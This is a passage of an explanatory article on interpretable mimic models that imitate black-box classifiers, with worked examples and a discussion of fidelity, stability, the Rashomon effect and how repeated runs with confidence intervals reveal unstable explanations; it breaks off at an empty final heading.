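# Stability of mimic models: comparing interpretable surrogates across repeated training runs

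## What a mimic model is and what fidelity and stability mean

A mimic model is a simple, readable model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complex one, called the black box. The black box may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Such models often predict well, but nobody can follow in detail how they get from an input to an answer. The mimic model is small enough for a person to understand on one page, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula. If it gives nearly the same answers as the black box, people read it as an account of how the black box works. Craven and Shavlik were already extracting trees from trained neural networks in 1995. Mimic models are now also called surrogates, imitators, or students, with the black box as the teacher.

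Readers can rely on a mimic model's account of a black box to the extent that the model has fidelity and stability. Fidelity is how closely the mimic model's predictions match the black box's. Stability is how similar the mimic models are when someone repeats the same training procedure. In *CDT*, a study of trees that imitate agents trained by trial and error, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) count both as parts of a mimic model's reliability and say that fidelity alone is not enough.

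### The training procedure

Suppose a hospital has a black-box model that uses a patient's record to predict "high risk" or "low risk" of diabetes. The doctors want to know what drives its predictions, so an analyst does the following.

1. Train the black box on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, then leave it unchanged.
2. Draw a set of inputs, that is, patient records without outcomes.
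3. Run the black box on each record and write down its answer as the label. The true outcomes play no further part.
4. Fit a small decision tree to these records and labels.
5. Read the tree as an explanation of the black box.

The resulting tree might have three questions. The first is whether the patient is over 50. For patients over 50, the next question is whether they have high cholesterol, and for the rest it is whether they smoke. A "yes" to the second question leads to "high risk" in either age group. A doctor reading this tree will probably conclude that the black box relies on age first and that smoking matters mainly in younger patients.

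*ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying explanations, uses five lines of Python to train a neural network, collect its predicted labels and fit a tree at most three levels deep. In that example the network relabels its own training inputs, but other studies generate artificial inputs, called a pseudo-sample. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) does this by taking real records, adding random noise to the numerical features and occasionally moving a categorical feature to a neighbouring category. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs and samples from it. Its diabetes study had only 404 training patients, described by 384 features, but the black box can label any number of artificial patients. However, each new draw gives the tree a new training set.

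### How a hard decision tree grows

In a hard decision tree, every node sends an input down exactly one branch, usually by comparing one feature with a threshold. (Soft and cascading trees, which Ding and colleagues study, instead give a probability of going left or right.) Checking every possible tree would take far too long, so the standard algorithm, CART, works greedily. Starting at the top node, it scores every candidate split, each a feature paired with a threshold, and keeps the best. It then divides the data and repeats the process in each branch until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. It never revises an earlier split. Other solvers search for an optimal tree as a whole. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that analysts could apply them to mimic models by replacing the true labels with the black box's outputs.

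The usual score for classification is Gini impurity. If a share $p_i$ of the inputs at a node carries label $i$, out of $k$ possible labels, the impurity is

$$g = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

A node's impurity is the probability that two inputs picked at random from it (with replacement) have different labels. It is zero when all the labels are the same. The algorithm chooses the split that lowers impurity most, weighting each branch by its share of the node's inputs.

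Suppose a black box labels 40 of 100 patients high risk and the other 60 low risk. Half of the patients are over 50 years old, and the black box labels 35 of them high risk, compared with 5 in the younger half.

Before the split: $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$

After it: $0.5\,(1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2) + 0.5\,(1 - 0.1^2 - 0.9^2) = 0.30$

The tree could instead split on cholesterol. If 40 patients have high cholesterol, 30 of them high risk, and 10 of the other 60 are high risk, the weighted impurity after this split is about 0.317. That is slightly higher than the impurity after splitting on age, so age is the better split.

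The analyst repeats the procedure with a fresh draw of 100 patients. The cholesterol counts happen to be the same, and the only difference is that 34 of the patients over 50 are high risk instead of 35, and 6 of the younger ones instead of 5. The impurity after the age split is now about 0.323, which is higher than after the cholesterol split, so the tree splits on cholesterol first.

Changing the first question also changes everything below it. In the first tree, the algorithm chose the second question on the left using 50 patients over 50. In the second tree, it chose that question using 40 patients with high cholesterol, of any age. Because the groups differ, every candidate split has a different score. The smoking question in the first tree came from looking at patients under 50 as a group. The second tree has no such group at that position, so another feature may well replace smoking.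 A doctor who sees only the second tree will conclude that the black box relies on cholesterol first, and may not learn about smoking at all, even though the black box has not changed.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker attribute the high variability of greedy trees to this cascade. They add that the lowest nodes vary most, which is a problem because explanations of single predictions typically depend on those nodes. A reader who wants only the black box's overall behaviour can look at just the first few splits.

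### Fidelity and accuracy

Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the mimic model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for test inputs that played no part in fitting $g$. For classification, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they differ. When the output is a number, such as a cost, exact agreement is too much to ask. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use the coefficient of determination:

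$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the black box's average prediction. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the mimic model does no better than predicting that average for every input.

Papers measure fidelity in different ways, so their figures can rarely be compared directly. Bastani and colleagues report mean squared error for regression, where zero is perfect. For two-class problems they use the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *ExplainReduce* (2025), a paper on condensing many local explanations into a few, defines fidelity as an average loss, so lower fidelity is better, which the paper calls somewhat paradoxical.

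Each of these figures also describes a finite set of inputs. A tree can match the black box on every test case and still differ elsewhere. The combinatorial-optimisation survey distinguishes this empirical fidelity from exact equivalence, where $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input in the domain. Exact equivalence is sometimes possible. The survey cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), which shows that for any random forest, there is a single tree that reproduces it exactly. The same work shows that checking whether a given tree and a given forest are equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, people use empirical fidelity instead.

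Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares a model's predictions with the true labels $y_i$, which the formulas above do not use. Suppose a black box with two possible answers is right for 80% of patients and a tree agrees with it on 95%. The tree's accuracy is then between 75% and 85%, depending on whether the black box was right or wrong where the two disagree. If the black box is poor, a tree with high fidelity to it will be poor too. On a small prostate cancer dataset, Bastani and colleagues' random forest had an F1 score of only 0.749 against the true labels, while the tree they extracted from it scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions.

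In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear model to mimic the network.

| Model | Compared with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mimic model | the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Linear mimic model | actual costs | 0.67 |
| Neural network | actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained directly on costs | actual costs | 0.78 |

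The mimic model follows the network closely but predicts costs worse than an ordinary linear model built without the network. Eshbaugh gives these figures without error bars, so their exact size is somewhat uncertain. The weaker cost predictions are not a problem if the aim was to describe the network, but it would be a mistake to treat the mimic model's coefficients as a description of what makes insurance expensive.

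### Stability

Fidelity belongs to one mimic model and one black box, and an analyst can compute it after a single run. Stability cannot come from a single run, because it is a property of the training procedure. To measure it, the analyst keeps the black box and the procedure fixed, completes $K$ runs, and compares the resulting mimic models $g_1, \dots, g_K$ with one another. A common way to summarise the comparison is the average over all pairs:

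$$\text{stability} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b} s(g_a, g_b)$$

The function $s$ gives the similarity of two mimic models, for instance the share of nodes at which two trees test the same feature. Ten runs give 45 pairs of models to compare. Calling a single tree "stable" can at best mean that the procedure that produced it keeps producing similar trees.

Studies also differ in what they let vary. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker hold one random forest fixed and repeatedly grow trees from it, each with a new pseudo-sample. Herbinger and colleagues call a tree algorithm stable if it divides the inputs the same way when refitted on slightly different training data. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, distinguish Monte Carlo variability, which comes from drawing a new pseudo-sample, from uncertainty in the black box itself, which would have been different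 if trained on other real data. A larger pseudo-sample reduces Monte Carlo variability, but only more real data reduces the uncertainty in the black box. A stability figure computed with the black box held fixed does not include that uncertainty.

A stability figure means little without a fidelity figure, because a mimic model can be stable just by being too crude to vary. A procedure that returns the same one-question tree every time is perfectly stable, however badly that tree matches the black box. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) similarly argues that the near-perfect stability of linear explanations of single predictions is often due to the inflexibility of the linear model.

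Robustness to small changes in the input is different from stability, although papers often use the same word for both. Robustness concerns whether one explanation method gives similar explanations for similar inputs, such as two nearly identical patients. Stability concerns how much the explanation of the same input, or of the whole model, changes over several runs. In the three-question tree, if every run puts the first split at age 50, the procedure is perfectly stable, yet patients aged 50 and 51 with otherwise equal records land in different branches and get different explanations. The neural-tree paper uses "stability" for repeated runs and "regularity" for neighbouring inputs. *ExplainReduce* defines "instability" by how well an explanation for one input carries over to its nearest neighbours, which is robustness in the sense used here. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues,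 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists fidelity, continuity and consistency as separate requirements. The wider literature has not settled on one set of names, so readers have to check what a study repeated or changed when it claims "stable explanations".

### Two uses of a mimic tree

How much instability in the procedure matters depends on what the tree is for. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distinguish between using the tree to make predictions in place of the black box and using it to help people understand the black box.

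Their depression example belongs to the first case. They started from 836 people's answers to an 88-question survey, trained a random forest to predict the clinical diagnosis, and grew a tree from the forest. The tree serves as a screening tool with at most five questions per patient, and they report 90% consistency for it. If a clinic screens with this tree, the path a patient takes through it is the actual reason for the result. Another run might have produced five other questions that work equally well, but the explanation the patient received would still be true. A clinic may still have practical reasons for not wanting its questionnaire to change, and they did stabilise this tree.

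In the second case, the black box still makes the decisions and the tree serves as evidence about it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also grew a tree from a forest that predicts reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, so that people could inspect it for explicit racial bias. If race appeared near the top of the tree in one run and nowhere in the next, neither tree alone would justify a conclusion about the forest. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker require explanations to be reproducible in this kind of case.

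Bastani and colleagues gave their diabetes tree a careful reading of this second kind. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classed those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received preventive advice. Bastani and colleagues checked that the pattern was also present in the forest and in the data. Without such a check, the branch would have been evidence about the forest only to the extent that other runs also produced it.

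## Why high fidelity does not make the explanation reliable

Ding and colleagues argue against relying on fidelity alone. If a tree matches a black box on nearly every input, it seems natural to trust what the tree shows about the black box. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) makes a mild form of this claim, that the interpretable model reflects the statistical properties of the complex one as long as the approximation is good. Ding and colleagues' argument can be set out in three steps.

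1. Fidelity compares only predictions.
2. People read an explanation from the inside of the mimic model, that is, from the features it tests, their order and their weights.
3. Many different insides can give the same predictions, so a high fidelity score does not settle which explanation the analyst ends up with.

Explanations are hard to check directly because, unlike predictions, they usually have no known correct answer to be compared with. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) gives this as the reason many researchers use stability as a practical proxy for reliability. An explanation that changes dramatically after a small change to the data or the model is unlikely to be reliable. A stable explanation can still be wrong, so the proxy works better for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. Herbinger and colleagues likewise score their surrogate trees separately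 on fidelity, interpretability and stability.

### Twelve perfect trees for one black box

Suppose the hospital's black box labels a patient high risk when the patient has at least two of three features: age over 50, high cholesterol, and smoking. Suppose also that half the patients have each feature, independently of the other two, so all eight combinations are equally common. The black box is then a majority vote that gives the three features equal weight.

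A tree that reproduces this black box might test age first. Patients over 50 are high risk if they have at least one other risk factor, so the tree tests their cholesterol, labels them "high risk" if it is high, and otherwise tests smoking. Younger patients are high risk only if they have both of the other risk factors, so the tree tests their cholesterol, labels them "low risk" if it is normal, and otherwise tests smoking. This tree has five nodes, not counting the leaves, and matches the black box on all eight kinds of patient.

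Age, cholesterol or smoking can go at the root, and the other two features can go in either order in each branch. That makes $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ different five-node trees, all with 100% fidelity. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a tree's perfect fidelity which feature is at its root.

The greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing among the twelve trees either. The Gini impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.375 at the first split, whichever feature the algorithm picks. In a small pseudo-sample, chance differences in the counts will decide the split. A larger pseudo-sample makes those differences smaller, but it does not make any one split the best. If all eight combinations appear equally often, the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. With random tie-breaking, two runs put the same feature at the top one time in three and produce the same tree one time in twelve. Software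 that always takes the first column would give the same tree every time, but the root would then depend on the order of the columns.

Many different models often predict about equally well but differ in which variables appear to matter. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In one of his examples, a linear regression may use only five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them fit the data almost as well as the best one.

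Breiman was writing about models of real outcomes, where several models might tie because data is scarce. Data is not scarce for mimic models, but in the hospital example, an analyst who knew the black box's answer for every possible patient would still have twelve trees to choose from.

Points systems can have the same problem as trees. Suppose a system gives a patient 1 point for being over 50, 10 for high cholesterol and 10 for smoking, and predicts high risk above 10.5 points. Any two risk factors add up to at least 11 points and no single one exceeds 10, so this system also reproduces the majority vote perfectly. So does a system that gives 7 points for each. A doctor reading the first system would conclude that age hardly counts. The nodes of a soft decision tree contain weighted sums of this kind, and Ding and colleagues read feature importance from those weights.

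*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) covers additive explanations, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. If the black box's function is not additive, no unique additive explanation characterises it perfectly. The majority vote is not additive, because whether smoking changes a patient's label depends on the other two features.

### Different functions with the same fidelity

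All twelve trees compute the same function, and they differ only in how someone would draw them. When fidelity is below 100%, mimic models can also differ in their predictions. Suppose the doctors want a tree with only one split. Whichever feature it uses, the tree predicts high risk when that feature is present:

| Over 50 | High cholesterol | Smokes | Black box | Age tree | Cholesterol tree | Smoking tree |
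|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | low | low | low | low |
| yes | no | no | low | **high** | low | low |
| no | yes | no | low | low | **high** | low |
| no | no | yes | low | low | low | **high** |
| yes | yes | no | high | high | high | **low** |
| yes | no | yes | high | high | **low** | high |
| no | yes | yes | high | **low** | high | high |
| yes | yes | yes | high | high | high | high |

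The bold entries are errors. Each tree makes two, so each has 75% fidelity. No two trees make an error on the same kind of patient, so any two disagree on four of the eight rows, or 50% of patients, even though all three are equally faithful to the black box.

There is a limit to how far this can go. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two mimic models of the black box $f$, with error shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ on the same inputs. Where $g_1$ and $g_2$ give different answers, they cannot both match $f$, so at least one of them is wrong. Therefore

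$$P(g_1 \neq g_2) \le P(g_1 \neq f) + P(g_2 \neq f) = e_1 + e_2$$

If two mimic models both have fidelity $1-e$, they agree on at least a fraction $1-2e$ of the inputs. This bound holds for any kind of model and any number of labels. The one-split trees agree on exactly this minimum, $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, so no general bound based on fidelity alone can be tighter. Two mimic models with 95% fidelity must agree on at least 90% of inputs, and two with 80% fidelity on at least 60%, but at 50% fidelity the bound falls to zero.

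Real pairs will often agree more than this. When there are only two labels, two models that both err on an input give the same wrong answer. If $b$ is the share of inputs on which both err, their agreement is exactly $1 - 2e + 2b$. Two trees that err on the same hard-to-classify patients can therefore agree with each other more often than either agrees with the black box.

The bound supports part of the claim in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. Statistical properties that depend only on predictions do carry over when fidelity is high. For example, the share of patients that a mimic model labels high risk can differ from the black box's share by at most $e$. But high fidelity does not determine the tree's structure, since twelve trees remain even at $e = 0$, where the bound forces all predictions to agree.

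Ding and colleagues, for example, trained three soft trees of depth 5, with the same settings, to imitate a hand-written controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. The trees predicted the controller's actions with test accuracies of 95.88%, 97.93% and 97.79%. If all three were scored on the same test data, any two must have agreed on at least 93.6% of it. Ding and colleagues then used three methods to calculate the importance of each of the eight input features at every moment of one recorded landing. They used the same recording for all three trees, because trees that steer differently would otherwise have encountered different situations. With each method, the importances differed considerably between the trees. Ding and colleagues plot these differences but do not quantify them, so it is hard to say how large they are compared with the small differences in the trees' predictions.

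An analyst can check whether two hard trees are the same function by comparing their leaves. Each leaf assigns one label to a region of the input space. The trees are equivalent if every two leaves with overlapping regions, one from each tree, have the same label. Two trees with 32 leaves each have 1,024 pairs of leaves to compare, which a computer can do almost instantly.

### One random forest and a hundred trees

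The majority vote has perfect ties, which real black boxes may lack. *Approximation Trees*, a 2018 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, has more direct evidence on how fidelity and structure behave in practice. In their first experiment, they simulated data with five features and two outcomes, using a rule that was itself almost a tree and therefore suited a mimic tree well. They trained random forests of 100 trees on 1,000 data points each, and grew five-layer mimic trees from them.

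At each node, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm draws more pseudo-samples until a statistical test finds a clear best split or the number of pseudo-samples reaches a cap. They set the cap to 10,000, then 100,000, then 1,000,000, and ran the algorithm 100 times with each. On average, the mimic trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs, and raising the cap did not significantly change this. With the lower caps, however, 100 runs on one fixed forest produced several different trees, while with a cap of 1,000,000 all 100 runs produced the same one. The fidelity figures alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the highest cap.

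One weakness of this experiment is that fidelity and structure counts were measured on different sets of trees. Zhou and colleagues generated new data and trained a new forest in every repetition when measuring fidelity, but kept one forest fixed when counting structures. The 95% fidelity is therefore an average over many forests, and they do not report fidelity separately for the trees whose structures they counted. This probably does not change the conclusion, but it would have been better to measure both on the same trees.

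In 2024, Zhou and colleagues published a journal version in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* that adds a table of the mimic trees' accuracy and fidelity on real-world datasets under different caps. They report that both remain unchanged as the cap varies, and they describe this as expected and even guaranteed by the way distillation works. It is reasonable to expect this, since two nearly tied splits lower the impurity by nearly the same amount. But "guaranteed" seems too strong, because the subtrees that grow below two tied splits may not fit the black box equally well.

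Both versions also compare the adaptive algorithm with a simpler baseline. The baseline draws one pseudo-sample at the root, nine times the size of the training data, and uses it all the way down. It can choose from the same candidate splits. For each of eight real datasets, Zhou and colleagues trained one forest and grew 100 trees from it with each method, up to six layers deep. The adaptive algorithm could draw up to 500,000 pseudo-samples per node. The preprint gives these counts:

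| Dataset | Distinct trees, baseline | Distinct trees, adaptive | Runs giving the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression survey | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

On five of the eight datasets, the baseline never produced the same tree twice. Zhou and colleagues plot fidelity for seven of the datasets, and on those both methods agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, with no significant difference between them. An ordinary CART tree, trained on the true labels without using the forest, agreed with the forest about as often. So in these experiments, fidelity did not distinguish the method that usually produced the same tree from the one that almost never did, or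 either of them from a tree that was not a mimic model.

The counts may make the baseline look worse than it is. Two trees count as the same only if every feature and threshold matches, and a full six-layer tree has 31 splits. Zhou and colleagues point out that if each split independently came out the same 95% of the time, the whole tree would come out the same in only about 20% of runs ($0.95^{31} \approx 0.2$). Some of the baseline's 100 "different" trees may differ only in a threshold near the bottom. A measure that matches trees node by node would count the splits they share. The counts also do not distinguish trees that make the same predictions from trees that make different ones. Two trees with 80% fidelity could disagree with each other on up to 40% of inputs.

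Stability improved least on the car dataset, where the number of distinct trees fell from 70 to 41. Exact or near ties, like those in the majority vote, would have this effect, but Zhou and colleagues do not say whether ties are the cause.

For the journal version, they repeated the test on breast cancer data with a small neural network as the black box. The baseline was slightly more stable than with a random forest. They attribute this to the network's predicted probabilities, which were close to 0 or 1 because the task was easy. A higher cap again reduced the number of distinct trees, so the effect is not limited to random forests.

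Similar evidence exists outside the work on mimic trees. *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk on feature importance, reports a large empirical study in which feature-based interpretations were far less reliable than predictions.

### Are equivalent trees all correct explanations?

Someone could accept all this and still argue that it does not matter which tree the analyst gets. If twelve trees compute the same function as the black box, perhaps all twelve are correct explanations of it, just as $2+3$ and $4+1$ are both correct ways of writing 5.

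This is right for statements about predictions. "Patients over 50 with high cholesterol are high risk" is true of the black box, whichever tree the doctor uses to work it out. The trees also agree on what would change a prediction. All twelve label a 60-year-old smoker with normal cholesterol high risk, and would label him low risk if he did not smoke.

Reading a single path takes more care. For a patient who is over 50, has high cholesterol and does not smoke, four of the twelve trees reach "high risk" after testing only age and cholesterol. The other eight also test smoking, so their explanation is "over 50, high cholesterol, non-smoker". This accurately describes a group of high-risk patients, but a doctor could easily conclude that smoking status affected the result, even though the black box would have given a smoker the same label.

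The objection fails for claims such as "age matters most". Readers often treat the feature at the root of a tree as the most important one. The root is age in four of the twelve trees, cholesterol in four and smoking in four. The black box treats all three features alike, so the ranking a reader takes from any one of these trees is false.

A numerical importance score does not necessarily help. A common one adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the Gini impurity, weighting every split by the share of patients who reach it. Take the tree that tests age first, then cholesterol, then smoking:

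- Age lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375 at the root, which gives it 0.125.
- Cholesterol lowers it from 0.375 to 0.25 in two nodes that each receive half the patients, so it also gets 0.125 in total.
- Smoking lowers it from 0.5 to 0 in two nodes that each receive a quarter of the patients, which makes 0.25.

Smoking gets half of the total importance even though the tree tests it last, and a reader going by position would have ranked it lowest. If the analyst reran the procedure and got the tree with smoking at the root and age tested last, age would get the score of 0.25 instead.

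The analyst can avoid this by defining importance in terms of predictions alone, for example as the share of patients whose label would change if a given feature were different. For the majority vote, this share is 50% for each feature, because a feature decides the result exactly when the other two disagree. All twelve trees give the same share, as any equivalent tree must.

That solution depends on the trees being equivalent, which a fidelity score below 100% rules out. In the one-split age tree, changing a patient's age group always changes the label, and changing either of the other features never does. The same is true of cholesterol in the cholesterol tree. Both trees have 75% fidelity, yet for every feature they are off by 50 percentage points on how often changing it changes the original model's label. A mimic model can be wrong about the effect of a change only if it misclassifies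 the patient before or after it. When the features are independent and both values of each are equally likely, as here, the error is therefore at most $2e$, where $e$ is the share of patients the mimic model misclassifies. At 95% fidelity the limit is 10 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

A claim about which feature matters most therefore needs its own evidence. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) develops tests of whether the top-ranked features are the correct ones with high probability. The paper applies these tests to SHAP and LIME, two widely used feature-scoring methods whose results can vary because the methods rely on random sampling.

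In the tree that Zhou and colleagues extracted from their forest for predicting reoffending, race appears at only one of the 15 splits. That split is in the lowest of four layers, and 918 of the 7,214 defendants in the data reach it. If another run produced the same tree without this split, the tree would not use race, but its predictions could differ for at most those 918 people, or about 13%, and its fidelity might be almost the same. The preprint's counts of distinct trees cover eight other datasets, so they do not show how often the race split would reappear.

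## How to set up the repeated runs

To find out how often the race split would reappear, an analyst would have to grow the tree many times from the same forest and count the trees that contain the split. The analyst must first decide what may vary between runs, because that choice determines what the count measures.

| What changes between runs | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-sample | Whether the explanation depends on which artificial inputs the analyst happened to draw |
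| Mimic model's starting weights | Whether training from another starting point leads to another explanation |
| Order of the training batches | Whether the same data in another order leads to another explanation |
| Original training data | Whether other real records from the same population would have led to another explanation |
| Black box | Whether a retrained black box would get another explanation |

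Starting weights and batch order matter only for models that learn by gradual adjustment, such as soft trees, which start with random weights and update them after each batch of inputs. A greedy hard tree has no starting weights or batches, so for a given pseudo-sample only random tie-breaking can change it.

Ding and colleagues trained five trees per setting on one dataset, in batches of 1,280 inputs. They do not say what differed between the runs. It was probably the starting weights and the batch order, but their results cannot show how much each contributed.

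The original training data can affect a mimic tree even if the black box stays the same. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker derive their artificial records from real ones and consider only split thresholds based on the real records. A different set of patients would therefore change both the artificial records and the thresholds.

The black box can also change while its training data stays the same. Madhyastha and Jain (*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, 2019) found that changing the random seed used to train a model can make several kinds of explanation less consistent. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (*Beyond Sparsity*, 2017) trained ten neural networks from different random starting weights and fitted a tree to each. Seven of the ten trees had the same structure. Because the networks differed, this count is not comparable with a count of trees fitted to one fixed forest.

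### Monte Carlo variability and uncertainty in the black box

The statistical model of Zhou, Xu and Hooker shows why a larger pseudo-sample reduces only the first of these. Suppose two candidate trees compete to explain the hospital's black box, one with age at the root and one with cholesterol. The analyst keeps the tree with the lower average loss on $n$ artificial patients. If the age tree is truly better by $\mu$, and the difference in loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ from patient to patient, the observed gap is approximately normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. A run then picks the cholesterol tree with probability

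$$P\left(Z > \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, this happens in about 15% of runs when $n$ is 1,000, and in fewer than one run in 2,000 when $n$ is 10,000.

Suppose the hospital then retrains the black box on different patients, and the cholesterol tree is better by 0.01 for the new version. With 10,000 artificial patients, almost every run on the old black box gives the age tree, and almost every run on the new one gives the cholesterol tree. Using more artificial patients makes each result more certain but does not make the two results agree.

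Neither Zhou, Zhou and Hooker nor Zhou, Xu and Hooker measured how much the trees would change with a different black box. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention bootstrapping as one way to measure this, by resampling the real records with replacement and retraining the black box each time. They warn that this may take too much computing time and may give inconsistent estimates of the uncertainty.

An analyst with enough resources could measure both kinds of variation in one design, for example by training five black boxes and growing ten trees from each. The 50 trees form 225 pairs that share a black box and 1,000 pairs that do not. Similarity within the 225 pairs reflects Monte Carlo variability alone. If similarity is clearly lower in the other 1,000, the black box also affects the trees. The similarity within the 225 pairs is enough for doctors who only want to understand the one model their hospital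 uses, but general claims about models trained on such patients require both measurements.

### Why fixing the seed is not enough

A seed is the number a program starts from when it generates random numbers. Running the same software with the same seed normally produces the same pseudo-sample, starting weights and tree, so a colleague can check the computation by repeating it.

Repeating runs with a fixed seed does not show what another seed would have produced. For example, a procedure that ignores the black box and picks the root feature at random would return the same tree in every run with the seed fixed at 42, and would get a perfect stability score.

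The seed has to change between runs. *LEMON* (2021), a paper on explaining predictions about whether two database entries refer to the same thing, defines stability as the expected similarity of two explanations of the same input made with different seeds. Zhou, Xu and Hooker used a new seed for each of their 100 pseudo-samples. It helps to give the pseudo-sample, the starting weights and the batch order separate seeds, so that the analyst can change one without changing the others. The analyst should choose the seeds in advance and report every run, since picking the most sensible-looking tree afterwards would hide the instability.

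Fixing a seed is useful for comparing settings. Wu and colleagues started their networks from the same seed when they compared different strengths of a training penalty, so different starting weights could not explain the differences in results. Ideally, one would repeat such a comparison with several seeds, in case the penalty's effect depends on the starting weights.

### What to hold fixed

Only the draw of artificial inputs should change between runs. The depth limit, the other training settings and the distribution the inputs come from should stay the same. Researchers should also report these settings. Wu and colleagues give the penalty strength used for their seven matching trees as 7,000 in the main text and 1,000 in the appendix, so it is unclear which a replication should use.

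The input distribution alone can affect stability. Zhou, Xu and Hooker usually generated artificial records close to real ones, but in one test they drew each feature independently. Trees of depth 3 became more stable, while the stability of deeper trees stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Independent draws cover more of the input space, which makes it easier to tell candidate trees apart, but some of the differences may lie in combinations of features that rarely occur in practice.

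Comparing trees of different depths shows how much the explanation depends on the analyst's choice of depth, which is separate from stability. If a greedy tree with three levels of questions and another with five are grown from the same pseudo-sample with the same tie-breaking, their first three levels are identical, because the algorithm never revises an earlier split. If both trees are full, they share 7 of the larger tree's 31 splits. A score that divides shared splits by the larger total would be 23%, although nothing random has changed. In a soft tree, training adjusts all the weights together, so a change in depth can alter even the root.

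Ding and colleagues rightly compare tree depths separately from repeated runs. They trained one soft tree each at depths 3, 5 and 7, with accuracies of 87.35%, 95.23% and 97.50%, and another three trees at depth 5. The accuracies of those three differ by up to 2.05 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.27 points between the single trees of depths 5 and 7, so one tree per depth is too few to separate the effect of depth from chance. The single trees also had only 40 passes through the data, compared with 80 for the other three.

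### How many runs

$R$ runs give $R(R-1)/2$ pairs of trees, so 5 runs give 10 pairs, 10 give 45 and 100 give 4,950. The pairs are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. If nine of ten trees are identical and one is different, that one tree differs from the others in nine pairs and lowers the share of matching pairs from 100% to 80%.

Suppose a procedure produces four structures with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the share of pairs that match has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent would give about 7 points and an interval that is far too narrow.

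The analyst should resample runs instead of pairs. With ten runs, this means drawing ten with replacement, averaging the similarity over all pairs in the draw, and repeating a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is an approximate 95% interval. A draw will usually contain some runs more than once, and the analyst should leave out pairs of a run with itself, because they always match perfectly. With only five runs, the interval will be rough.

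An exact binomial interval can be used to estimate how often a particular structure appears, since each run either has it or does not. For Wu and colleagues' 7 out of 10 runs, the 95% interval is about 35% to 93%. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker obtained the depression-screening tree in 86 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of about 78% to 92%. These intervals are somewhat optimistic when the analyst picks the most common structure after seeing the results. Choosing the structure from a first set of runs and counting it in a second avoids this problem.

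Perfect agreement leaves some uncertainty too. If all five runs give the same tree, the true share could still be as low as 48%. The lower limit is 69% for ten out of ten and 96% for 100 out of 100.

Ten runs are enough to show that a procedure is very unstable, but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If 70% of runs share a structure, the confidence interval is 55% to 82% with 50 runs and 60% to 79% with 100. Small hard trees are quick enough to grow 100 times, but retraining the black box can take much longer. Wu and colleagues report that one run on one ordinary processor takes up to 3.7 hours for their small synthetic task and about five days for their speech recordings.

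The share of the most common structure is also different from the chance that two runs match. If the structures occur with shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two independent runs give the same one with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

In an experiment by Zhou, Xu and Hooker on breast-screening data, with 1,000 artificial records per run and no stabilisation, the four most common structures appeared in 44%, 20%, 18% and 9% of runs. Two randomly chosen runs would therefore have the same structure only about 28% of the time.

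### Reference points for the score

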